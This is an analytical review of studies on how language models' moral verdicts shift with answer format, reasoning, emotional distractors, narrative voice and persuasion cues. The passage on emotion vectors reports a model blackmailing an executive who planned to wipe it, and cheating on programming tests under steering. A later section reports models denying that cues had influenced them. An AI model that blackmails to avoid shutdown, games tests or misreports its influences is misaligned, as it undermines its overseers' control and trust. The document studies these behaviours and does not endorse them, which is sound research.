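Huang calls m the model's susceptibility. It is how far the format shifts the answer, in the same units as θ. The other number, s, measures decisiveness. When s is small, the answer jumps from almost certain rejection to almost certain endorsement as θ passes zero. A larger s makes the change more gradual. In log-odds, the dilemma contributes θ/s and the format adds or subtracts m/s.

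Suppose a hypothetical model has m = −0.2 and s = 0.2. If it is torn (θ = 0), it endorses the cost–benefit course with probability 0.27 when endorsing means answering "yes" and 0.73 when it means answering "no". If it strongly favors the course (θ = 0.8), the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.99. The model is equally susceptible in both cases, but the format can reverse its verdict only when it is torn. For a less decisive model with the same m but s = 0.5, the probability when torn would move only from 0.40 to 0.60.

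A low average bias can therefore have different causes, and Huang found three among the real models. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to torn on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, and the format has the most influence when a model is close to torn. Its fitted susceptibility to the word was still only −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.09, which is good evidence of robustness to the word, though this model had a verdict attachment of +0.22. Gemini 3 Flash also looked unbiased, but it was close to torn on just three dilemmas. The fit suggests that it has a sizable lean toward "no" that rarely shows because its views are usually firm. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning was so decisive (s = 0.03) that the data hardly constrain its susceptibility.

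Comparing GPT-5.4 mini with Sonnet 4.5 also helps evaluate the charitable reading of a double "no". Both models were torn on nearly every dilemma, but the word term was −0.03 for GPT-5.4 mini and −0.70 for Sonnet 4.5, so being undecided doesn't by itself make a model answer "no".

Huang tested the equation on Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking by predicting its answers to ten new dilemmas from its earlier m and s and its new ratings. The predicted average word term was −0.44, and the observed average was −0.49. For position, the predicted average was −0.37 and the observed average was −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of only 0.20 and 0.39. For position, reusing the average from the old dilemmas would have been more accurate. The equation helps explain why close calls move, but it can't reliably predict which verdict will flip.

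### Reasoning settings

Switching reasoning on doesn't guarantee that a model will reason, so a comparison between "reasoning on" and "reasoning off" can involve little or no reasoning in either condition. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 5 used none in 99.1%. When Sonnet 4.6 had a budget of 8,000 tokens, it typically used seven.

The largest pulls shrank when models reasoned at length. Sonnet 4.5's contrast shrank by 0.70, or about three-quarters, Haiku 4.5's by 0.31, and Opus 5's by 0.28. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly eliminated the pull toward the last option (from −0.13 to −0.02) but had no clear effect on the pull toward "no". Huang collected those maximum-effort answers about two weeks after the others, so a change in the service could have contributed.

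OpenAI's models followed no simple pattern. GPT-5.4 mini's contrast was +0.01 without reasoning, +0.19 at low effort and +0.11 at high effort, so a little reasoning made it less consistent. Luna's contrast stayed between −0.07 and −0.09, but its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22, an improvement that the ordinary test would not have detected.

Reasoning also made answers follow the ratings more sharply in two smaller open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, and s fell by about half in both. Sharper answers are not always more consistent, though, since Nemotron's yes-or-no bias grew.

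### Letting the model answer in its own words

The most direct way to avoid the answer format is to leave it out. Huang described each dilemma and its two courses of action, and asked the model to state its decision in its own words. A second model then recorded which course the reply had chosen, if any. Two such judges, from different model families, each worked through 23,035 replies from 21 of the 23 configurations. (Haiku 4.5 was not included.)

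Both judges found a clear decision in 97.5% of the replies. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both had scored, and every disagreement was about whether the model had decided at all. Swapping the order of the judge's own options, or giving them neutral labels, never reversed its reading. Huang also read 120 deliberately difficult replies and nearly always agreed with the judges on which course a model had chosen, but less often on whether it had chosen one.

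Huang counts the high rate of decisions as further evidence that the models weren't simply neutral. This evidence is weak because at least one version of the prompt began with "You must decide." A model that would otherwise not take a side may pick one when told to. The free-text results are a more convincing check on direction. Across dilemmas, the decisions correlated with θ at a median of 0.87, and equally well with z, the stance left over after averaging out the yes-or-no pull.

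### What remains when the format is removed

In the models with the largest contrasts, the answer format accounts for nearly all of the reversal between "approve" and "oppose". The same models' ratings were far steadier, so their moral judgments are much more stable than their yes-or-no answers suggest. When Huang changed the scale, direction or wording of the rating questions, estimates of θ typically had a standard deviation of about 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1, and no more than 0.21 in any configuration.

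The variation of 0.14 comes mostly from the form of the question. In the median configuration, differences between forms accounted for about 90% of the variance, and repeating the same form accounted for only 10%. Asking a model the same question 50 times therefore gives a precise estimate of its answer to that question, but researchers have to vary the form to estimate its judgment. Balancing "yes" and "no" is an easy first step, though it would not have revealed Luna's tendency to give affirmative answers.

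Some disagreements between models also persist across every change of format. On a dilemma set in Rwanda, most models strongly preferred the moral rule, while Gemini 3 Flash gave the cost–benefit option nearly the highest possible score (θ = +0.99). It also argued for that option in its explanations and chose it in free text. This looks like a difference in moral view, and a study with a single yes-or-no question could easily have missed it or mistaken it for an effect of the format.

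Models seem to keep some of their preference for inaction when they give ratings. Huang doesn't test for this, but the published ratings allow a rough check because several dilemmas come in two versions, one where the cost–benefit course means acting and one where it means holding back. For a dilemma about an endowment, all 23 configurations rated the cost–benefit course more favorably when it meant holding back. The rating from Opus 5 without thinking rose from −0.50 to +0.43. All 23 also shifted in this direction on assisted suicide, though by less, while dilemmas about medicine and a ransom showed no consistent difference. A dislike of the word "yes" can't explain the shifts, since these ratings don't involve answering "yes" or "no".

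A steady θ is evidence that a model has a consistent stance on a case, but not that it deliberated to reach it. A heuristic field with fixed weights would also give the same story nearly the same rating on any scale. Huang varied only the questions, so we can't tell from these results whether an irrelevant detail in the story would have changed θ.

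## Emotional content that has no bearing on the case

Researchers call an emotional text or image that has no bearing on the case a moral distractor. For example, a model might read about a foul smell at a train station before deciding whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run later that day. The smell is not a reason to ignore the victim, so if reading about it makes the model less likely to choose helping, the smell has acted as a cue. Distractors test for heuristic reasoning more directly than changes to the question do, because they add material that a careful judge would ignore.

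### Sixty distractors

For *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Andrew Shaw and colleagues collected 30 short texts and 30 images, with equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative ones. The texts came from a database of first-person stories that readers had rated for pleasantness. One positive story describes a slow Saturday breakfast with the newspaper. A neutral one describes brushing out a beehive hairdo after a party. In a negative one, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve outside a station.

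To keep the stories irrelevant, the researchers removed those with grave events, moral lessons or a mood that changed partway through. They rewrote the rest in the second person and put the word "Later" between story and question. For the images, they chose subjects such as scenery, walls and garbage, and left out people and animals. They don't claim that the material is irrelevant for every purpose. A story in which a man grabs your sleeve, for example, might give you a reason to be wary of strangers, which could matter in a few dilemmas.

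The models then answered questions from three collections. MoralChoice has 687 clear scenarios and 680 ambiguous ones, each with a question about which of two actions "you" would take. The second set was 500 short questions from Norm Bank about whether an action is wrong. The third was 250 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The distractor stories placed before the questions average 941 characters, about 16 times the 57-character average of the Norm Bank questions.

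For MoralChoice, the measure is

M = P(rule-following act) / (P(rule-following act) + P(rule-breaking act)).

If a model assigns a probability of 0.72 to helping the victim and 0.08 to ignoring the victim, M is 0.90. Shaw and colleagues averaged M over both orders of the options and over ten moral rules.

### Results in clear cases

The table shows the average M in clear scenarios, in percent.

| | No story | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
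|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2 | 74.7 | 75.7 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 86.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 98.8 |

Llama-3.2-3B chose the right act almost 30 percentage points less often after negative stories, a drop of just over 30% from its starting rate. This is the study's headline result, but the model also chose the wrong act far more often after a story about a hairdo. Neutral stories caused a drop about two thirds as large as negative stories did, and the drop after pleasant stories was slightly larger than after neutral ones.

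Qwen3-4B provides better evidence of an emotional effect. It stayed near 99% with neutral and positive stories and dropped only with negative ones. Gemma-3-4B lost about two points and GPT-4.1 about one. All but GPT-4.1 are small open models, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4.1, so the large effects come from systems well below the current frontier.

Negative stories also produced the lowest scores in ambiguous dilemmas, but the differences were smaller. Qwen3-4B scored 66.9% after neutral stories and 61.4% after negative ones. For Gemma-3-4B and GPT-4.1, scores did not change significantly from the condition without a story.

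### A strong cue or a lost thread

In the weighted-sum formula, a cue that lowers a probability from 0.95 to 0.65 subtracts about 2.3 from the log-odds, nearly three times the invented weight for the farmer's phone. The same cue would lower a probability of 0.5 to 0.09, so it would outweigh many of the real reasons in ordinary cases.

Llama-3.2-3B's other scores don't seem consistent with a fixed cue of that size. A cue that strong should have lowered an evenly balanced case to around 10%, but the model's average in ambiguous dilemmas fell only from 56% to 51%. This may be partly because both actions in these dilemmas break some rule, so a push toward rule-breaking partly cancels out in the average.

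It is simpler to suppose that the model sometimes loses track of the question. Because every dilemma appears with the options in both orders, a model that picks a letter regardless of content scores 50%. Suppose Llama-3.2-3B does this in a share x of cases and otherwise answers as before. Then, in clear scenarios,

M = (1 − x) × 0.962 + x × 0.50.

The observed scores give x = 0.44 for neutral stories and x = 0.64 for negative ones. With these shares, the model should score about 53% and 52% in ambiguous dilemmas, and it scored 52% and 51%. This is a rough calculation from published averages, but it fits much better than a fixed cue does.

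It also helps explain why larger models sometimes seemed more sensitive to distractors than smaller ones in the same family. Gemma-3-270M scored 49% with no story, which is what guessing would produce. Its score therefore had little room to fall, and no story moved it by much more than a point.

Qwen3-4B's results need a different explanation, because neutral stories did not hurt its performance. The model may have treated the question as a request to predict what the user would do. The prompt contains a story about "you", followed by the question "Which of the following would you do?" In one reasoning trace, about a messy roommate, the model wrote that "maybe the user is in a bad mood" and considered how that might affect the decision. If it was making a prediction, the unpleasant story was relevant, because a person's mood is evidence about what they will do.

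The trace is only suggestive, because Shaw and colleagues read the traces by hand, give no count of such remarks, and took the traces from a setting in which the distractors had little effect. Asking "Which of these should you do?" would be a simple test. Until someone runs it, the large falls in MoralChoice fit a change in how the model reads the task, or a failure to read it, better than a small influence on its moral judgment.

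### Judging other people

The question "Is this action wrong?" leaves less room for predicting anyone's behavior. For Norm Bank, the researchers put the distractor in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's question. Negative stories raised the average probability of "wrong" relative to neutral ones, from 17% to 33% in Qwen3-4B, from 35% to 50% in Gemma-3-4B and from 79% to 83% in Llama-3.2-3B.

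In log-odds, these shifts are about 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. A moderate cue that adds to the action's own contribution would produce shifts like these, so this is the study's best evidence for a heuristic field. GPT-4.1 does not fit the pattern. Its probability of "wrong" rose from 29.0% without a story to 32.8% with a negative one, but neutral stories raised it further, to 35.5%. Those changes are statistically significant, but the unpleasantness of the stories can't have caused them.

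In the Reddit posts, negative stories made the verdict that everyone behaved badly more common, raising it from 0% to 7% in Gemma-3-4B. Shaw and colleagues take this as a sign of greater disapproval. Yet Qwen3-4B blamed the poster alone far less often, down from 49% to 12%. The combined share of the two verdicts that blame the poster fell from 52% to 19% in Qwen3-4B and from 49% to 35% in Llama-3.2-3B. Two of the three small models therefore became more lenient toward the poster, which a rule that unpleasant words count toward "wrong" can't explain.

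None of GPT-4.1's verdicts on the posts changed significantly from the condition without a story. The researchers also used a classifier to score all the models' explanations for themes such as harm and fairness. The scores typically changed by less than 2%, so the moral themes of the explanations stayed much the same even where verdicts changed.

### Images, instructions and reasoning

Images had weaker effects than stories in the two small models tested with images, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B. Negative images never lowered the average M by more than about 1.1 points compared with no image. This doesn't necessarily mean these models are more robust to images than to text, because a photograph of garbage probably carries less emotion than a page about a menacing stranger.

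Telling models to ignore morally irrelevant context had mixed results in clear scenarios. It cut Qwen3-4B's fall from 11.9 points to 1.8, but Llama-3.2-3B's fall grew slightly, from 29.7 to 31.1, and Gemma-3-4B's from 1.7 to 2.8. Shaw and colleagues conclude that the biases are deeply embedded, which seems too strong for Qwen3-4B. Such an instruction works only if the model can still follow the question, and Llama-3.2-3B may often have failed to do so.

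Reasoning reduced the effect of emotional stories in the one model tested with it, Qwen3-4B. On a smaller set of 50 clear scenarios, negative stories lowered its score by 7.4 points with reasoning off and 1.2 points with reasoning on. With reasoning on, the model still chose the rule-following act 98% of the time.

### Emotions that belong to the narrator

Emotional words can also describe the person whose act is being judged. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, had GPT-5.1 write two versions of each of several thousand short descriptions, one with a positive emotion added and one with a negative emotion. "Buying a purebred puppy" instead of adopting one from a shelter became "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy" in one version and "Feeling remorse" in the other. Seven models rated how acceptable each act was, from 1 to 7.

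On 4,678 contested everyday situations, Qwen-3-8B raised its acceptability ratings by an average of 1.21 points for positive emotions and lowered them by 1.15 for negative ones. GPT-5.1's ratings changed by only +0.12 and −0.24, and Gemini 3 Flash's fell slightly for both. Ratings from Qwen3-30B and GPT-OSS-20B rose by 0.64 and 0.79 for positive emotions but also rose slightly for negative ones. Only four of the seven models showed the expected pattern of higher ratings for positive emotions and lower ratings for negative ones. Remorse, though unpleasant, tended to raise ratings, and relief tended to lower them.

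A narrator's feelings can be evidence about motives, so these emotions are not moral distractors. One template began "Out of [emotion]", which states a motive. The results for remorse suggest that the models respond to more than how pleasant an emotion is. People often forgive someone who regrets an act, and the models may have learned this pattern.

A second dataset comes closer to testing the weighted sum. It has groups of four claims that differ by a few words, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, expecting your boyfriend to take you to dinner is reasonable on your anniversary and unreasonable because you cheated on him. Saim and Jiang added the same emotion to all four claims in a group. If an emotion added a fixed amount to every verdict, the reasonable claims should still have been rated above the unreasonable ones. Negative emotions reversed the order in 20% of groups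 in Llama-3.1-8B and in 3% in GPT-5.1.

Some reversals may be chance variation between answers. Others may arise because the emotion means something different in each claim. For example, remorse makes sense in someone who has cheated but is baffling in someone looking forward to an anniversary. A model that responds to this difference is interpreting the emotion in light of the facts rather than adding their separate effects.

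Four people also rated 100 of the everyday situations in all three versions. Their average ratings rose by 0.20 with positive emotions and by 0.25 with negative ones, and only one of the four showed the pattern common in the smaller models. Saim and Jiang call this difference an alignment gap. Four raters are too few to establish how people respond, and GPT-5.1's shifts were about as small as theirs.

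### Disgust and perceived harm

A researcher can avoid arguments about relevance by inducing an emotion without adding any text. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) did this by steering models with a vector for each emotion, and compared steering with prompts that told the model to feel the emotion. The models were open and mostly small, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families.

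In the disgust experiment, the models read short cases of harm, unfairness and impurity. One of them, about a man who cooks and eats his dog after a car kills it, closely resembles one of Haidt's stories. The models rated their agreement with several statements on a scale of 1 to 5. Condemnation was the average of the ratings for wrongness and deserved punishment, and perceived harm was the average of those for harm and bad consequences.

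Disgust raised condemnation under both methods. The link between perceived harm and condemnation largely survived, so the acts that a model rated as more harmful still drew more condemnation. A simple equation describes this result:

condemnation = a + b × perceived harm + d.

Here a is a baseline, b is the weight of harm, and d is a fixed contribution from disgust. Since d is the same for every case, it raises all the verdicts equally without changing their order, as an irrelevant cue in a heuristic field would.

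The link would also remain if disgust raised condemnation by making the acts seem more harmful, which is closer to Schein and Gray's theory, or if steering made a model agree with any negative statement. Separating these possibilities would require checking whether disgust raises condemnation among cases with the same harm rating. Tak and colleagues report that disgust mainly shifted condemnation upward in Qwen3-4B. This favors a contribution separate from perceived harm, but the rank correlations they use to measure the link can't settle the question.

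Results from the prompts are harder to interpret. In one gambling task example, the model works out that the gamble pays more on average, but declines it because the user seems to want a display of fear. The model is following an instruction about how to act. Tak and colleagues found that such prompts often produced extreme effects, while steering produced more gradual ones.

They also found that reasoning could strengthen an emotional effect. Under steering with anger, models that reasoned first tended to assign more blame and punishment in legal cases. With reasoning off, the effect shrank, disappeared or reversed in some models. This seems to conflict with the distractor results for Qwen3-4B, but the interventions differ. A model can disregard a story at the start of a prompt while it reasons, whereas steering acts on every word of the reasoning, so the emotion affects the reasoning itself.

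### Emotion vectors and conduct

The most detailed study of this kind concerns a model's behavior rather than its moral judgments. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's hidden states over the stories for each emotion, then subtracted the average over all emotions. The resulting vectors responded to meaning as well as emotional words. In the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", changing only the dose from safe to dangerous changed their activity.

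The researchers then steered the model in a test where it works as an email assistant. It learns that an executive plans to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Steering toward "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 (5% of the typical length of a hidden state) led to blackmail in 72% of trials, and steering away from "calm" led to it in 66%. The rate was 0% when they steered away from "desperate" or toward "calm".

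A similar pattern appeared in programming tasks whose tests the model could pass only by cheating. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering against "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering toward it. In some of these trials, the model's text showed no sign of desperation.

Steering toward "happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail, so pleasantness alone doesn't explain the results. Steering toward anger increased blackmail at low strength, but at high strength the model tended to expose the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing "nervous" activity made the model blackmail more often and express fewer moral doubts. In one trial it described its plan as "ethically justified". That comes close to a change in moral verdict, but the experiments didn't measure verdicts separately from conduct.

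Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and say they don't imply that the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) questions even the functional label, because the vectors change the model's output without reorganizing attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in living things. The interventions still show that emotion concepts can change the behavior of a model that was at the frontier in early 2026, but they don't show that an irrelevant story would activate the same vectors strongly enough to matter.

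The vectors also track whichever emotion matters at the current point in the text. They don't linger like a mood or, by themselves, keep a lasting record of how anyone feels. If a foul smell in the opening story affects a later verdict, the model probably draws on the earlier words again through its attention heads.

### Weak evidence from people

The distractor study is modeled on psychology research, where the corresponding effects are weak or disputed. The experiments it cites on the smell of cinnamon rolls (1997) and on noise (1975) measured how readily people helped others, so they are poor evidence about moral judgments.

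The research on disgust is more relevant. In 2005, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt used hypnosis to make people feel disgust at an ordinary word, and those people condemned acts more harshly when the description contained it. Other researchers reported that a disgusting odor reduced support for gay marriage. Shaw and colleagues also compare their Norm Bank results with a 2011 study of disgust and political attitudes. But that study compared people who react strongly to disgusting images with people who don't, so it can't show that a passing feeling changes anyone's verdict.

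Tak and colleagues acknowledge that the size and reliability of some of these effects are still disputed, citing a 2015 meta-analysis by Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin. It pooled 50 studies in which people felt disgust from an unrelated source while making moral judgments. The average effect was about a tenth of a standard deviation (d = 0.11), and it disappeared after a correction for publication bias (d = −0.01).

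In 2011, Kendall Eskine and colleagues reported that people who had just drunk something bitter judged moral violations more harshly. A direct replication by eleven research teams, with more than 1,100 people in total, found no reliable effect.

When a negative story doubles Qwen3-4B's probability of answering "wrong", the model may be following a pattern it picked up from how people write, since the corresponding human bias isn't well established. Shaw and colleagues suggest that stories often use a bad experience to excuse bad behavior. A model trained on such stories could learn a strong link between unpleasant events and bad choices, even if a bad smell hardly changes what people think is wrong.

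## Added detail, point of view and social cues

Most of the irrelevant detail in real moral stories is unemotional, such as the weather, the teller's height or what the teller's friends thought. People describing a quarrel also tell it from their own side. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested how much these things matter, using 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose posts from January to March 2025 to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training.

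### Eleven versions of a quarrel

Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in eleven ways. Three were surface edits that removed a background sentence, changed a trivial detail, or added an irrelevant one, such as a remark that the day was unusually warm. Two changed the point of view. One of these kept the first person but dropped the forum's slang, and the other retold the story neutrally, calling the narrator "the main person". The remaining six added a persuasion cue, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

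Four models, all since replaced, judged every version. They could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. A verdict counted as changed if it differed from the model's most common verdict in three runs on the original post. The table shows the percentage of changed verdicts. Its last column shows how often the three runs on the original gave different verdicts.

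| | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion cues | Original runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 12.1 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1 | 22.8 | 10.7 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 10.6 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6 | 30.2 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| All four | 7.5 | 24.3 | 10.8 | 8.3 |

Changing the point of view altered verdicts about three times as often as surface edits did. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same after surface edits but changed with the point of view.

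Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the last column as a noise floor and conclude that surface edits had little effect beyond chance. I think this sets the floor too high, because three runs are more likely to disagree with each other than one new run is to differ from their majority. If a model gives a second verdict one time in ten, three runs disagree 27% of the time, but a new run differs from the majority only 12% of the time. By the same calculation, the column's average of 8.3% implies that between 3% and 5.5% of verdicts would change by chance. Surface edits probably did change a few verdicts, most clearly in GPT-4.1. Some of those changes may have been justified, since the edit that removed a sentence could delete useful information. In a post about body image, it deleted the narrator's height and weight.

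If a model's moral judgment doesn't change when a remark about warm weather is added, that is also weak evidence against a heuristic field. Warm weather isn't a sign of harm, so a model that adds up harm features would give it no weight either.

### Voice or question

A change in labels may also explain the large effect of point of view. The original posts came with the forum's own question and labels, such as "You're the Asshole", while the rewritten posts came with different labels, such as "At fault". The new labels could have changed a verdict as easily as the new point of view.

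In a separate experiment that left the posts unchanged, asking for the explanation before the verdict altered 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions into the system prompt altered 22.5%. We can't simply subtract these figures from the 24.3%, because this experiment used a sample with equal numbers of four kinds of verdict. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blame the other party, and those are the most stable. Still, the way the question was asked could account for a good part of the apparent effect of voice.

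The third-person version also changed the tone, because Gemini had instructions to describe events neutrally. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that such rewriting can subtly change how intentional an act seems. So voice, tone and question together matter much more than surface noise, but we don't know how much of their effect is due to voice. Using the same question and labels for every version would help separate it out.

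Giving the models only a post, without asking them to judge it, had the largest effect. The share of replies that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% of replies gave no verdict. Another model sorted these replies into the five categories and matched human raters only about half the time. Agreement was much better on whether a reply blamed the narrator at all, so the fall in blame is probably real.

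### Close cases and self-defense

Verdicts changed most often in cases where the model was already inconsistent. For 200 posts, the researchers collected 15 replies per model and measured how far the verdicts spread:

E = −(1 / log 5) × Σ p log p, with the sum running over the five verdicts.

Here p is the share of replies that gave a given verdict. E is 0 if the model always gives the same verdict and 1 if it gives all five equally often. If twelve replies blame the other party and three blame no one, E is 0.31. When E is 0.05, the fitted chance that an edit changes the verdict is between 15% and 25%, depending on the model. When E is 0.4, it is between 35% and 55%. Huang similarly found that changing the answer format mostly reverses verdicts that are close to a tie.

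Verdicts that blamed the other party changed least often (8.9%), followed by those that blamed the narrator (29.8%), everyone (50.6%) and no one (54.0%). This order is more trustworthy than the exact percentages, which are inconsistent with the overall rate. Since 55.6% of verdicts blamed the other party, the percentages imply that at least 18% of all verdicts changed, but only 12.4% did across all edits. In 58% of the changes, the narrator went from blamed to not blamed or the reverse, which would have mattered to someone asking for advice.

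In one post, a man's girlfriend asked him for a cup of Earl Grey. He questioned her choice because caffeine makes her anxious, and she felt judged. Three of the four models blamed no one. After Gemini replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models switched to blaming him. Across the collection, such self-defense raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, while reports that other people disapproved raised it by 4.3.

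Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models use a rule about credibility, trusting self-criticism and distrusting self-defense. They may be right, but the edits are also morally relevant. A friend who heard the whole story may know something the post leaves out. Gemini also had instructions to remove remarks that contradicted the cue, and in one post it deleted the narrator's remark about having "felt bad for blowing up". A judge who blames the narrator more after that edit may be responding to the missing regret.

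### Missing a fact and being moved by one

These edits mostly test whether models react to details they should ignore. Models can also overlook details they should notice, which *Discerning What Matters* comes closer to testing. Kilov and colleagues gave short moral stories to six models, none of them current, and to members of the public. Both groups had to list the morally relevant features, weight them, explain why they mattered, recommend an action, and say what other information would be useful.

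More than 500 judges in each experiment then compared pairs of answers. Kilov and colleagues turned these choices into a score β for each model, using the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(judges prefer i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βᵢ − βⱼ))).

The table shows scores for identifying relevant features, with the public's score set at 0. A model with a β of 0.33 would beat the human answer 58% of the time. A dash means the difference from the public's score was not statistically significant.

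| | 12 published stories | 12 new stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.33 | – |
| o1 | +0.24 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 | −0.35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | −0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

On the published stories, no model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks, and four models did better than people at identifying features. On the new stories, that advantage disappeared, and three models did worse than people.

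The new stories contain more irrelevant detail and fewer loaded words. In one, which the extended version of *Discerning What Matters* prints in full, Ethan visits a family to see whether their home is suitable for a rescue cat. It has rained, and a train passes outside. The family's three children are thin and wear threadbare clothes. Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat, and his boss tells him not to mention what he saw to anyone else. The question is what further action he should take. The word "neglect" never appears, so a model has to identify without that cue that the children may matter more than the cat.

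It isn't clear that the added detail caused the reversal. The new stories were also more plainly worded, and they were unpublished, so they couldn't have been in the models' training data. GPT-4o rewrote the stories, which might have given it an advantage in answering them. The researchers chose the best of several human answers for each story but used each model's first answer. Since every score is relative to the human answers, unusually good human answers to the new stories would lower all the models' scores.

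The judges may also have been poor at detecting differences in quality. Professional philosophers answered the new stories too, and the judges didn't rate their answers significantly better than the public's on any task. Ordinary people may be as good as philosophers at this, or the judges may have missed the difference. On average, nearly three-quarters of the judges sided with the majority on a given comparison, compared with the little over 60% expected if judges in groups of that size had chosen at random.

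Even so, the experiments illustrate why missing a relevant fact is a different failure from being influenced by an irrelevant one. A model makes the first error if its judgment doesn't take into account that the children are thin, and the second if it judges the family more harshly because it rained. The heuristic field is a hypothesis about the second error.

Suppose a story has ten relevant facts and ten irrelevant ones. One model uses all twenty, so irrelevant facts affect its answer. Another uses only three of the relevant facts and none of the irrelevant ones, so it misses seven facts that matter. A test for only one of these failures would give one of the models a perfect score. The judges' comparisons don't distinguish the failures either, because an answer could lose for omitting a relevant fact, such as the children, or for including an irrelevant one, such as the rain.

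### One named victim

A vivid detail can move people. In 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave people a chance to donate part of $5 they had just earned. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38, compared with $1.14 for those who read statistics about millions of hungry people. Psychologists call this the identifiable-victim effect.

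Later research has given little support to the identifiable victim effect. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found an average correlation of only 0.05. In 2023, Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the original design with about 1,000 people and found no effect. As with disgust, a model that favored a named victim might not be copying a reliable human bias. These experiments also measured donations rather than moral verdicts, so they compare imperfectly with a model that judges an act.

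### Cues that push both ways

If a test pushes a model in only one direction, a preference the model already had can look like an effect of the push. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) therefore used every cue twice, once in favor of each option. In their main task, a model chooses which of two groups to save from death, such as five young people or six old ones. The cues included a statement beginning "I personally would prefer to save", a claimed survey result, and three examples in which someone saved the smaller group.

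The models were DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B. The researchers ran the same test on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social stereotypes, and on DailyDilemmas, a collection of everyday conflicts between values. A cue changed the choice rate by an average of 15.0 percentage points in the rescue task, 17.7 on BBQ and 12.3 on DailyDilemmas. Repeating the test without a cue changed it by at most 2.5 points.

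To compare the two directions, Blandfort and colleagues calculate how far a cue moves the log-odds:

s(A) = log-odds of choosing A with a cue for A − log-odds of choosing A with no cue.

The same calculation gives s(B), and the asymmetry is s(B) − s(A). In an extreme case on BBQ, DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning chose one age group 47% of the time. Adding a sentence about which group a "helpful and thoughtful AI assistant" would favor moved the rate to 2% or 95%, depending on the group named. These are shifts of about 3.8 and 3.1 in log-odds, so both cues were very strong and the asymmetry was fairly small.

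A model that looks neutral can still be easier to push one way than the other. In the rescue task, 44% of the conditions with no detectable preference at the start showed this asymmetry to a significant degree. On BBQ, the figure was 39%, or 29% after correcting for the large number of tests.

Some cues backfired. Of the statistically significant effects, 17.7% in the rescue task and 10.5% on BBQ went against the cue, but almost none did on DailyDilemmas. Backfires were most common in GPT-5.2 without reasoning, where they made up about three-quarters of the significant effects on the rescue task and BBQ. When models wrote out their reasoning, they often mentioned fairness or discrimination in cases where the cue backfired.

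A simple weighted sum doesn't explain these results well, because a fixed weight for "the user prefers this group" should push equally hard for either group. Giving every combination of cue and group its own weight would only describe the results. Backfires are evidence that the cue and the group interact, but they don't show that the model thought carefully. It might be following a crude rule, such as favoring whichever group someone speaks against.

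Most of these cues also carry some information, so they aren't moral distractors. A survey shows what other people think, and an example may show what the user wants. The clearest exception is "It would make me really happy if you favored" one group, because pleasing the user is at most a weak reason to let the other group die.

### Denying the influence

After some choices, the researchers asked the model whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence it and whether the attempt had worked. In 78% of the trials with a significant backfire, the model identified the cue and reported that it had made no difference. Most of these trials came from GPT-5.2. DeepSeek V3.2 had few backfires in the rescue task, and it reported being influenced in 92% of them.

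Some of the denials could be true, because a shift in the overall rate doesn't mean that every choice changed. Suppose a model saves the old in 50 of 100 trials without a cue, but in only 30 of 100 with a cue that favors the old. It now saves the young in 70 trials, but it might have done so in 50 of those without the cue, so a denial could be true in up to 50 of the 70. The model is wrong to deny any influence across the whole set, but nobody can tell from a single trial whether its answer was false.

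### Reasoning and early verdicts

Blandfort and colleagues also tested models with reasoning switched on, mostly at a low setting. In the rescue task, reasoning made the models less sensitive to cues on average, and it reduced the effect of user preferences, emotional appeals and role-play by about 65%. But on BBQ, it increased average sensitivity in three of the four pairs they compared.

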